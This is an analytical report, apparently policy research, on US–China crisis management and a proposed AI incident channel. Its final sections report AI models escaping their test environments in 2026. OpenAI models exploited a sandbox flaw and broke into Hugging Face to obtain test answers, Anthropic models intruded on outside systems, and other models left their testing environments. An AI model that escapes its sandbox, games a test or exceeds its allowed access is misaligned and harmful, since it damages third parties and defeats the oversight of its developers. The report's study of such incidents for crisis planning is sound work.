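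Johnston finds that Chinese specialists have largely adopted American principles of crisis management. But he thinks those principles conflict with China's military doctrine, nationalism and decision-making institutions. He adds that most militaries probably face similar conflicts, because crisis management requires officers to accept less than they would want in a war.

The PLA has partly separated crises from war in its planning. In 2006 the Central Military Commission approved contingency plans for "sudden incidents", with military crises first on the list. PLA planners now class border crises as "non-war military actions", a category that resembles the American "military operations other than war". Johnston considers this potentially important because the PLA is recognising that force has different purposes in a crisis than in a war, even if its training does not yet reflect this.

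Adopting American principles did not mean giving up force. Another 2006 study, from the PLA National Defense University, credited American research on crises with part of Washington's success in handling them since the 1990s. According to Johnston's summary, those successes included the first Gulf War and Kosovo. The United States fought in both, and it bombed the Chinese embassy during the Kosovo campaign.

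Santoro and Johnston are therefore closer to agreement than their conclusions suggest. Santoro quotes the PLA's 2020 textbook as teaching that no military crisis ends without compromise and, in the next sentence, that the best compromise comes through "fierce gaming". Many American negotiators would agree with both sentences. Santoro and Hsiao also tend to compare Chinese writing about pressure with American requests for hotlines. The gap looks smaller when the Chinese writing is compared with American writing about pressure, such as Alexander George's.

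China may also have changed between the two studies. Johnston finished his in 2015, while Santoro used the 2020 textbook and a dialogue from December 2022, when relations were much worse. But the textbook's definition of a crisis still resembles the American one, and the book still recommends compromise, so Chinese specialists seem to have changed their view of the United States more than their concept of a crisis.

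### What the crisis data show

The International Crisis Behavior data allow a rough check on Chinese conduct. Johnston found that violence was China's main response in 50 per cent of crises where the main threat was to territory, and in 33 per cent of other crises. But there were only fourteen crises, probably eight territorial and six others judging by the percentages, so reclassifying a single response could erase the difference.

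Most of China's crises were over territory, and India's crises were over similar issues. Johnston suggests that new states often have to establish control of their borders, and that a nationalism built on memories of colonial mistreatment makes territory matter more. India is a democracy with a very different political tradition, so the resemblance is evidence against explaining China's crises by communism or Chinese culture alone.

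But states can quarrel over similar things and still behave differently. An earlier study by Johnston, which used a broader set of military disputes from 1949 to 1992, found that China tended to use more violence than India or the other major powers (quoted in Kai He, 2016, *China's foreign policy crises after the Cold War*). China also got into more disputes than most major powers, though not more than the United States. These data include border shootings that national leaders may never have dealt with. Together, the two studies suggest that territorial stakes explain why China gets into crises better than they explain how much violence it uses.

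The crisis data also cover recent behaviour poorly. As of 2007, the latest Chinese crisis they included was the 1995–1996 Taiwan crisis. Kai He notes that they leave out the embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision, the two confrontations from which specialists have drawn many of their conclusions about how China handles crises.

### Culture and self-image

Scholars who explain Chinese conduct by culture disagree about what the culture encourages. Wang Jisi and Xu Hui trace the maxim "just, advantageous, restrained" to a tradition that values morality and self-defence. The historian John Fairbank thought that Confucian culture made force a last resort. Johnston argued in earlier work that a more hard-headed tradition has greater influence in military crises. Andrew Scobell described a "cult of defence", in which leaders who see their wars as defensive find it easier to attack.

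Kai He objects that culture can't explain why leaders with similar backgrounds chose different policies in different crises. Jiang Zemin, for example, was much quicker to compromise in 2001 than in 1999. In 1993 his government went further and let the United States fully inspect the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship that Washington accused of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran. Beijing gave way even though it believed Washington had no legal right to demand an inspection.

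The evidence is better for a narrower claim about how Chinese leaders see their own country. According to Johnston, many people in China believe it is uniquely peaceful among the major powers, and Xi Jinping has said that the Chinese people have no "genes" for invasion. Research in social psychology suggests that this belief can make a crisis worse. People who feel threatened and think their own group is very different from others tend to have less empathy for outsiders, and to see their own moves as unavoidable and their opponent's as proof of hostility.

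The research is about people in general, so it is only suggestive about Chinese leaders. But it fits what Santoro heard at the 2022 dialogue, where Chinese participants told Americans to "self-reflect" about their bad relations with China, North Korea and Russia. Johnston warns that the effect may be strongest when Chinese and American beliefs in national exceptionalism meet in the same crisis.

### Political survival and its rivals

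Kai He attributes the changes in Chinese policy to how secure China's leaders feel. Like Levy's account of coercion, his argument draws on prospect theory, which links fear of loss to risk-taking. Leaders judge their chances of staying in power by how severe the crisis is, how much authority they have at home and how much pressure they face from abroad. They avoid risk and try to calm the crisis when their position looks safe, but are more likely to escalate when it looks bad, in the hope of improving it.

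The table lists the eight crises in the study, with China's response as Kai He classifies it.

| Crisis | Main opponent | What was at stake | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993, *Yinhe* | United States | Inspection of a ship | Full accommodation |
| 1995–1996, Taiwan Strait | United States and Taiwan | Taiwan's status | Military coercion |
| 1999, embassy bombing | United States | Chinese deaths and sovereignty | Diplomatic coercion |
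| 2001, EP-3 collision | United States | Surveillance flights and a lost pilot | Conditional accommodation |
| 2009, *Impeccable* | United States | Surveillance at sea | Conditional accommodation |
| 2010, fishing boat collision | Japan | Disputed islands | Diplomatic coercion |
| 2012, Scarborough Shoal | Philippines | Disputed reef | Diplomatic coercion |
| 2012, Japan's purchase of islands | Japan | Disputed islands | Diplomatic coercion |

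A simpler explanation, whether the crisis was over territory China claims, fits these cases nearly as well. China used coercion in all four crises over Taiwan or disputed islands and reefs, and it accommodated its opponent in three of the other four, all except the embassy bombing. Relative strength also fits fairly well, because China accommodated only the United States and used coercion against both Japan and the Philippines.

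Kai He accepts that several causes may lead to the same decision and does not try to disprove the other explanations. Two incidents in 2014 help a little in judging between them. China set up an oil rig near the Paracel Islands, in waters that Vietnam also claims, and withdrew it in July. That August, a Chinese fighter dangerously intercepted an American P-8 patrol plane over the South China Sea. The study describes China's policy in both cases as relatively accommodating and attributes this to Xi's quick consolidation of power and to the fact that neither the crises nor the outside pressure was severe. The rig is a useful case because China pulled back even though territory was at stake, but Beijing had started the dispute by putting the rig there.

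Concern for political survival is not unique to China. Patrick James and Enyu Zhang, whom Johnston cites, found that Chinese leaders are especially anxious to avoid political losses when they begin to consider a crisis, but the two scholars describe this as a common response among leaders.

### Weakness as a fact and as a belief

Brecher and Wilkenfeld found that crises started by a weaker state are less likely to turn violent, partly because the stronger side has other ways to get what it wants. Wang and Xu use the power gap to explain why none of the three Taiwan crises led to a large war between China and the United States. Kai He replies that this does not explain why a weaker China started those crises. In 1995 Beijing may have thought that staying quiet about Taiwan was the greater danger.

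The belief that China is weak, which some specialists use to justify secrecy, may also persist after China has become strong. Johnston found that the belief was still common in 2015 despite years of growth, because Chinese specialists often judge their country's progress against the United States. Neighbours such as Vietnam and the Philippines would then face a powerful country that still claims freedoms such as secrecy on the grounds that it is weak.

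### Who gets to advise the leader

Some of what looks like a Chinese concept of crisis may come from poor organisation. According to Johnston, the Communist Party set up a leading group on national security in 2000 to coordinate the agencies involved in a crisis, but Chinese specialists were disappointed with it. Officials often sent problems to leaders without worked-out options, so the leaders had to debate what was at stake and which reports to believe before they could choose a policy. The foreign ministry could not give the PLA instructions.

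The party created a higher-ranking National Security Committee in 2013, but by mid-2015 it was neither fully staffed nor working as a decision-making body. Chinese specialists also worried that leaders had little practice combining diplomacy with military signals. Leaders who begin by treating a crisis as diplomatic may be surprised by an opponent's first military move and overreact.

Jost (2023) offers a general theory of this kind of problem in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises*. In "integrated" institutions, diplomats, officers and intelligence officials all advise the leader and check each other's information. In "siloed" ones, each agency reports to the leader without sharing much with the others. In "fragmented" ones, the leader keeps the agencies out of the decision. China is more likely to miscalculate when its institutions are siloed or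 fragmented.

Before the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, for example, Mao had shut out much of the bureaucracy. According to Jost's *Bureaucracies at War*, Chinese diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe, but the institutions kept their doubts from reaching Mao effectively. Mastro (2025), reviewing the book in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reports that its theory also covers the EP-3 crisis, when a lack of checking between agencies made Chinese leaders too confident about how Washington would respond.

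The theory has broader evidence than the other explanations. Mastro describes data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015, in which states with integrated institutions were more likely to achieve their goals in crises. Institutions predicted results better than democracy did. President Eisenhower used an integrated system in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, while President Johnson relied on informal Tuesday lunches as the United States escalated in Vietnam.

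Leaders may choose the worse system because well-informed officials who talk to each other can embarrass or even remove them. Mastro raises two doubts about the theory. Officials may lack good information, and leaders may ignore accurate advice that doesn't fit their beliefs. It is also unclear which kind of institution works fastest in a crisis.

The theory can help explain why Chinese leaders misjudge an American response, but not whether they would rather calm a crisis or win it. It also offers another reason why signals fail. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025), a study of India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, finds that poor communication inside a government can garble what it tells other governments. Two countries could therefore misunderstand each other even if they shared every principle of crisis management.

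### What changes as China grows stronger

Most of these explanations don't require a distinctively Chinese concept of crisis. They also lead to different expectations about a stronger China.

| Explanation | Would it apply to other countries? | What to expect as China grows stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Only in part | Little change |
| Relative weakness | Yes, to any weaker state | Less reason for secrecy, but also less fear of fighting |
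| Territorial stakes | Yes, India's crises involve similar issues | Little change while the disputes remain |
| Political survival | Yes, to all leaders who want to stay in power | Less risk-taking if leaders feel secure |
| Decision-making bodies | Yes, the theory also covers India, Pakistan and the United States | No improvement unless leaders let agencies check each other |

As China grows stronger, it may become bolder before it becomes more open. Phillip Saunders and David Logan, also writing in Kamphausen's volume, expect a larger nuclear force to make China's leaders less vulnerable to American nuclear threats and more willing to start a conventional conflict. Santoro's explanation suggests that Beijing might value stability more if it became satisfied with the international order, but that could take a long time. Some Chinese experts expect more crises because a stronger China will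 have interests in more places.

The survival explanation implies a more hopeful forecast. Kai He argues that a strong China with secure leaders may be less dangerous than a stagnant one, and that the risk of escalation rises when power passes to a new leader. A transition to democracy could also be dangerous, because new leaders would face more challenges at home.

Hsiao is less hopeful, and expects Beijing to be more confrontational because decisions have become less collective and China's international environment has worsened. Jost (2021) gives reason to doubt the first part of her argument. *Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in Chinese Foreign Policy* finds that past Chinese errors came from how leaders dealt with their advisers, not from a lack of political accountability. If that still holds, the end of collective leadership matters less in itself than whether Xi's advisers can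 bring him unwelcome information, which the purges make harder.

### How far to trust the sources

Published PLA doctrine is good evidence of what officers learn, but weaker evidence of what China would do because, as Santoro points out, leaders in Beijing make the decisions, not PLA officers. American manuals have the same limitation.

The influence of civilian scholars is unknown. Sungmin Cho, in the collection by Hsiao and colleagues, notes that articles calling for dialogue passed censorship, which suggests that the Party tolerates the idea. But it is unclear whether leaders would act on it. It is just as unclear whether they would act on Chen Xiancai's article in praise of escalation, so Hsiao's case for a mismatch has this weakness too.

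Retired officers in simulations know how the PLA works, but they are speaking to Americans and will not bear the consequences of their choices. Their choices in a game probably reveal more than their speeches, because in a game they have to weigh one aim against another. Kai He interviewed former mid-level officials and scholars in 2012 and 2013, and acknowledges that some people censor themselves in interviews and that leaders protect their reputations in memoirs.

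American authors also have purposes that may shape their work. A China group at US Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war with China, co-hosted the conference that led to Kamphausen's volume. The command has good reason to study dangerous possibilities, and that may have influenced which questions were discussed there. Johnston and Santoro have both taken part in talks with Chinese specialists, and both recommend more talks. Their findings may still be right, but a finding is more convincing when Chinese and American authors agree on it or when the events themselves support it.

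### Which differences hold up

The best-supported difference is that Chinese leaders usually want to settle who is responsible before they bargain, while American leaders usually want to make contact first. Wu Xinbo and Michael Swaine both describe this pattern, and it fits the crises over the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter.

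The evidence of a disagreement over crisis channels is equally good. Beijing has publicly refused calls and suspended talks because of American policies, while Washington has asked for channels that would keep working during a quarrel. Washington has sometimes cut off contact too, so the difference lies mainly in what each government says the channels are for. Unlike American manuals, PLA textbooks also count armed clashes as part of a crisis. The texts clearly differ on this point, but it is uncertain how much the difference affects leaders.

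In other respects the two governments differ in degree. Both use pressure, look for gains, worry about public opinion at home and see their own actions as defensive. Beijing seems to care more about a public admission of fault, while Washington seems to care more about its credibility with allies. Chinese military writers discuss escalation as part of crisis management more openly than American officials do, though the United States has threatened force more often.

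The remaining contrasts are stereotypes. The word *weiji* does not show that Chinese leaders welcome crises, and Beijing does not always stand firm, as it showed in the *Yinhe* case. Washington does not always turn to procedures for de-escalation. The belief that China is peaceful by nature is also a stereotype, though one that many Chinese officials hold about their own country.

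## What have the two governments agreed about AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what either side must report or what should happen after an alert. The next session of the dialogue was due in November, but as of early December there appears to be no public report that it took place or that the channel is working.

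### From Geneva to the trade talks

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The results were modest, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

The delegations were poorly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. This difference resembles the pattern in military talks,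 but diplomats would probably have discussed the relationship whatever their government's ideas about crises.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks, the first official channel on AI, ended when the American administration changed, not because China suspended them. Asia Society attributes their end mainly to how they were staffed.

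Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). Officials then discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on the AI discussion. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

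According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, American officials wanted to raise their concern that a future Chinese model might match the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. They also wanted to discuss "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another company's. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the two sides to seek agreement only on basic terms, such as what counts as a "frontier" (most advanced) model.

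### What each government published

Xi and Trump discussed AI at the White House on 24 September. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and that humans must keep control of the technology. Trump said they should keep talking because AI concerns humanity's future.

Each government then published its own account. The American one is the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both accounts. The table compares them.

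| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
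| Incident line | They agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | They agreed to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that officials probably negotiated them together. Both governments called the November session the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York talks as the first.

Most obviously, the two governments use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" instead. The White House said that Xi had also agreed to the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Beijing has continued to use "artificial intelligence", including in its account of the leaders' November meeting.

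The two names should therefore cover the same systems. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so an official who understood the word that way might think a fault in an ordinary model did not need reporting. A joint definition of an incident would prevent this mistake, even if the two governments used different names for the technology.

A larger difference appeared when Bessent described the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China's public summary did not list these areas, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China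 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

Beijing may still accept them. Xi has called for human control in his own words, and the Chinese statement on the summit was brief. But the summary contains no Chinese commitment on testing before release, so American officials could not hold Beijing to one.

### What happened in November

Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks, and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

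BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. Trump could support an incident line and still hold that position, since a duty to report an accident does not limit what a company may build. Shared rules for testing models before release would be harder to reconcile with it.

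The next day Bessent announced a further agreement, on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version is broader and might cover a drone's choice of target, while the second might cover only the order to begin an operation.

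Either version would go beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the presidents made that statement together, while the evidence for the new agreement is what one American official said in a television interview. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would work by 28 November.

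Officials may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange due in November, or they may have held a separate session without announcing it. The presidents' December meeting in Miami would be a natural time to report progress publicly.

### Who answers the line?

EconoTimes reported that by 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel. Bessent and He Lifeng, who have led the talks, are an unlikely choice because they mainly handle economic policy. An urgent technical warning would need to reach, at any hour, someone who understands the system involved.

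A workable rule would have to name one office in each capital and give it technical staff and quick access to the national leaders. It would also have to set a time limit for acknowledging a message, even if a full answer took longer. Because the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration that followed the 2024 presidential election, career officials would be a safer choice for this office than political appointees.

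Companies will often know about an incident before their governments do. Each country would need to require AI developers to tell the office quickly. Otherwise, the office might learn of an American or Chinese accident from the country it was supposed to warn.

The two governments would also have to decide which line to use. If an AI system broke into a military network, officials could plausibly use the AI channel, the 2016 cybercrime hotline or the defence telephone link. They could send the first notice through the AI channel and require the office that receives it to inform the offices that handle the other two. Otherwise, an American official might warn a Chinese technology agency while Chinese military officers, unaware of the warning, prepared a response.

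### What must each side report?

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an AI incident calls for a warning. According to EconoTimes's summary of the article, he also says they have no common understanding of how to respond. A technical event could therefore look like an attack. He cites the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as an example of how two governments can communicate about incidents.

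Chinese specialists share this worry. *China US launch AI dialogue* quotes a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing who warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. A text from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) gives the same warning about cyber incidents involving AI.

Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report a serious incident involving its own models. Whether two incidents from 2026 would qualify depends on what counts as serious. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Reuters also reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into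 a bulletin board for other AI agents.

A better test than the amount of damage would be whether the other government could reasonably mistake an incident for an attack. A rule that covered only incidents that caused great damage would probably exclude the Australian one. But if the same model had entered a Chinese government database, Chinese officials would have needed to know quickly that no American agency had sent it.

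A rule based on that test would have to list the systems it covers, such as government networks, power grids, banks and military command. It would have to set a deadline, probably in hours. The first message could be short:

- when the incident began
- which systems it has affected, as far as anyone knows
- whether the AI system is still running
- whether the government sending the message ordered the action.

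This resembles the exchange of basic facts that American and Chinese private experts worked out for military incidents at sea and in the air. Neither government would have to reveal how the model worked.

The last item on the list is the hardest to trust, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it a malfunction. The sender should therefore include technical details that let the other side find and block the intruding software. These details would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, but a government that wanted the attack to succeed would be reluctant to provide them. Neither government is likely to report its own espionage, so no rule would cover every intrusion by an AI system.

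#### Harder cases

An American or Chinese AI company might lose control of a model that has not yet spread to the other country. The other government would want to know, but a warning could reveal how capable the model was or that the company's security was weak. The two governments could start with only the incidents that affect each other's systems, but they would then have no early warning of some of the most dangerous accidents.

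Models that anyone can download raise a different problem, because a person in a third country might use a Chinese model to attack an American company. A rule would have to specify whether the duty to report falls on the country where the model was developed or the one where it is running. The country where it is running usually has a better chance of stopping it. Brookings lists these open models among the issues still unsettled in the dialogue.

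Governments will also want to ask questions. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If the channel carried only reports about a government's own models, Washington could not use it to ask about such an attack. The rule should allow inquiries from either side and set a deadline for replies.

### What follows an alert?

A government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, possibly while the AI system is still causing damage. The rules would have to let it defend itself immediately, for example by disconnecting the affected network. They could also include a request not to retaliate for a fixed period while the sender tries to stop the system. Leaders might ignore that request, but it would give cautious officials a reason to wait.

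The sender would also have to try to stop the system, provide updates at set times and say when it believed the incident was over. The two governments would need to agree in advance whether they could publish each other's messages, since officials who feared a leak would write less.

The two governments would also need to agree on whether a warning counts as an admission of responsibility. Chinese leaders usually want to establish fault early, while American lawyers would probably advise against admitting it. If the governments agreed in writing that a warning does not determine who is at fault, officials could send one sooner, and Beijing could still demand an apology or compensation later.

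People are unlikely to follow such a procedure well the first time. The Tsinghua scholar suggests talks to agree on terms, and exercises in which the two countries work through the same imaginary incident, together or separately. Separate exercises would be easier to arrange, but officials would learn more from joint ones, because they could see how the other side read their messages.

### Testing models and keeping humans in control

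EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could slow it down.

Some Chinese experts favour a similarly modest start. The Tsinghua scholar calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow work such as technical exchanges on safety testing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of CISS, which has discussed AI with Brookings in unofficial talks for seven years. An American participant in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says the work rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust.

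Even a narrow exchange on testing needs limits. A test of whether a model can help someone break into a power grid may also show how to get that help from it. The two governments would have to decide which models and dangers to discuss, and whether to share only their methods or also their results. Methods would be easier to start with, because results would show each side how far the other had got. The governments would also need to agree on what counts as an advanced model, which was Triolo's modest hope for the first meeting.

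An agreement on human control would have to specify which decisions it covers and what the person must do. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system is "involved", but may have no real chance to object. A stronger rule would require that the person have enough time and information to refuse.

Tsinghua University's CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and recommends that the two countries identify red lines both can accept. A red line might allow AI to help detect a missile launch but forbid it to order a response. Neither country is likely to let the other inspect these systems, so for now such a rule would be a declaration, and neither could verify that the other was following it.

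### Would the line stay open?

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. The history of the military hotlines supports this argument, because American officials have repeatedly failed to reach their Chinese counterparts at tense moments. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would show each side how long a reply normally takes and let officials get to know their counterparts.

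Regular use of the channel would not stop either government from deliberately suspending it, and its link to trade increases that risk. China's Commerce Ministry said that follow-up work would continue under the trade consultation mechanism. The governments may have included AI in the trade talks because those talks have the leaders' attention, but a dispute over tariffs or computer chips could now interrupt work on AI safety too.

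One encouraging sign is that Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and spoke in favour of coordination on AI safety, even though Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier. But Beijing had other reasons to go ahead with the meeting, since it was hosting a regional summit and wanted to preserve a trade truce. An American arms sale to Taiwan would be a harder test of Beijing's willingness to keep talking.

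The two governments could agree in writing to keep the incident channel open when they suspend other talks. Beijing might break that promise in a serious quarrel, but it would then have to explain why it closed a line meant for accidents. If Chinese officials refused to make the promise, American officials would know before a crisis that they needed another way to send a warning.

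## How would these expectations meet in a crisis over AI capabilities?

No AI incident has yet caused a crisis between the United States and China. But AI companies have disclosed how their models broke into outside systems in 2026, and past confrontations show how the two governments behave after an accident. The two hypothetical cases below combine this evidence, and the moves in them are inferences from past crises and simulations. The first is better grounded because accidents much like it have happened. The second, in which one government demands that the other stop developing an AI system, has no close precedent.

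### Models that left their tests

Companies test how well a new model can hack by telling it to break into a practice target. Several models have attacked real targets instead. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers and reached internal datasets and credentials. The company did not yet know which model was responsible or whether it was publicly downloadable, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

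Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing on hacking problems with some safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

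OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models broke into the systems of three organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside computers. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

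Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May. Google did not confirm this until September. Months can therefore pass before a victim, or a victim's government, learns what happened.

Beijing does not automatically turn an American AI accident into a political dispute. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports the facts without blaming Washington. So does the agency's later Chinese-language report on a fourth Anthropic incident, *美企披露又一起AI模型侵入第三方系统事件* (吴 2026). However, neither mentions a Chinese victim.

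### Case one: an American model damages Chinese systems

Suppose an American company tests a model's hacking skills and accidentally leaves it connected to the internet. The practice target happens to share its name with a Chinese port operator. The model breaks into the operator's network and deletes records, and two container terminals stop work. Nobody is hurt. Most of this has a precedent. One of Anthropic's models attacked a real company that shared a name with its practice target and deleted some of the company's records.

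On the first day, the port's engineers can see that an AI system has broken in, but they can't tell who was running it. The attack came through a hijacked account on an ordinary web service, a method that OpenAI's models also used. Chinese investigators don't need American help to work out much of what happened. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analysed its own break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because the safeguards on the leading models it tried first blocked the work. But the investigators can't learn from the port's computers what the people running the test intended.

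The Chinese foreign ministry asks whether the United States is responsible. American officials check with the military and the intelligence agencies and answer that it is not. They are being honest, since the company has not yet read its own logs, but this may be the most damaging thing they say that week. Once the company discovers the truth, Washington has to correct its denial, and Chinese officials who already suspected a lie will take the correction as proof. It would be safer to say that no government agency ordered the attack and that officials are asking American AI companies whether a test went wrong.

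On the second day, the company finds the test and stops it. Washington sends Beijing the times and network addresses involved, offers technical help to clean the port's computers, and proposes a call between the presidents. American officials think they are being unusually open. Chinese leaders, who have not yet agreed on what happened, may think Washington wants them to accept its explanation before they have investigated.

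By asking for Xi in the proposed call, Washington could also turn an accident at a port into a question of national dignity. According to the Quincy Institute's manual, one well-informed Chinese participant said that Xi would probably become involved in a crisis only if people had died or someone had fired shots. Others said that the head of the Central Foreign Affairs Office, which serves the Party's foreign affairs commission, might decide whether to bring a crisis to him. A call between technical officials would be less risky. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, gives expertise as one of the main reasons for a separate AI line.

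#### Was it an accident?

On the third day, Beijing replies by asking who is to blame and whether this was really an accident. American officials answer that it was, because nobody chose the port as a target. Chinese officials can reply that the company built a model that could hack, switched off its safeguards, ordered it to attack something and failed to check its internet connection. Both descriptions are accurate, so the two governments could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to call the event an accident. After the Belgrade bombing, by contrast, they disagreed about what American officials had known.

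The language of software engineering could make a crisis worse. Anthropic wrote that it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators avoid blaming individuals so that people will admit mistakes. Chinese officials who have just asked who is to blame could hear the phrase as a refusal to answer. But Anthropic also wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Xinhua put this more strongly, reporting that the company "takes full responsibility". In 2001, two Chinese translations of "very sorry" similarly let each government interpret the American statement in its own way, so a carefully worded statement from a company might also satisfy Beijing.

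The explanation may change over the following weeks. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. By September, Anthropic had found the fourth incident and changed its assessment. It concluded that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It also regretted relying only on what a model had written to make strong claims about what the model believed.

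If Washington had given Beijing its July explanation as established fact, its September explanation would look like an admission that it had lied. American officials should therefore say which early findings might change, although this will make their first message less reassuring.

#### How case one could end

Beijing would probably demand more than it expected to get, perhaps an end to all hacking tests by American companies, much as Jiang Zemin demanded an end to surveillance flights in 2001. Washington would refuse, but could accept stricter rules for isolating test computers, which the companies need anyway.

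The company also gives the two governments a way out of the crisis that they lacked in 1999 and 2001. It can apologise and pay for the damage, Beijing can blame it without accusing the American government of an attack, and Washington can express regret without admitting to one. This would be harder if the company also supplied the Pentagon, and harder still if the same failure had shut down a hospital and killed patients.

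### The same accident in reverse

Now suppose a Chinese company's model shuts down an American port. Chinese models have also behaved unexpectedly in tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a British government testing environment, according to an American security firm's research, which is described in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

In October the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an Alibaba model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a security test, but the test environment blocked it. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the model was trying to send only a line of test text. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model did the task correctly when the company ran it again. But AsiaOne's headline, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach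 Beijing server in test* (2026), shows how easily this can sound like espionage. The model may have produced an Alibaba address that was common in its training data, but American officials facing a damaged port might find that hard to believe.

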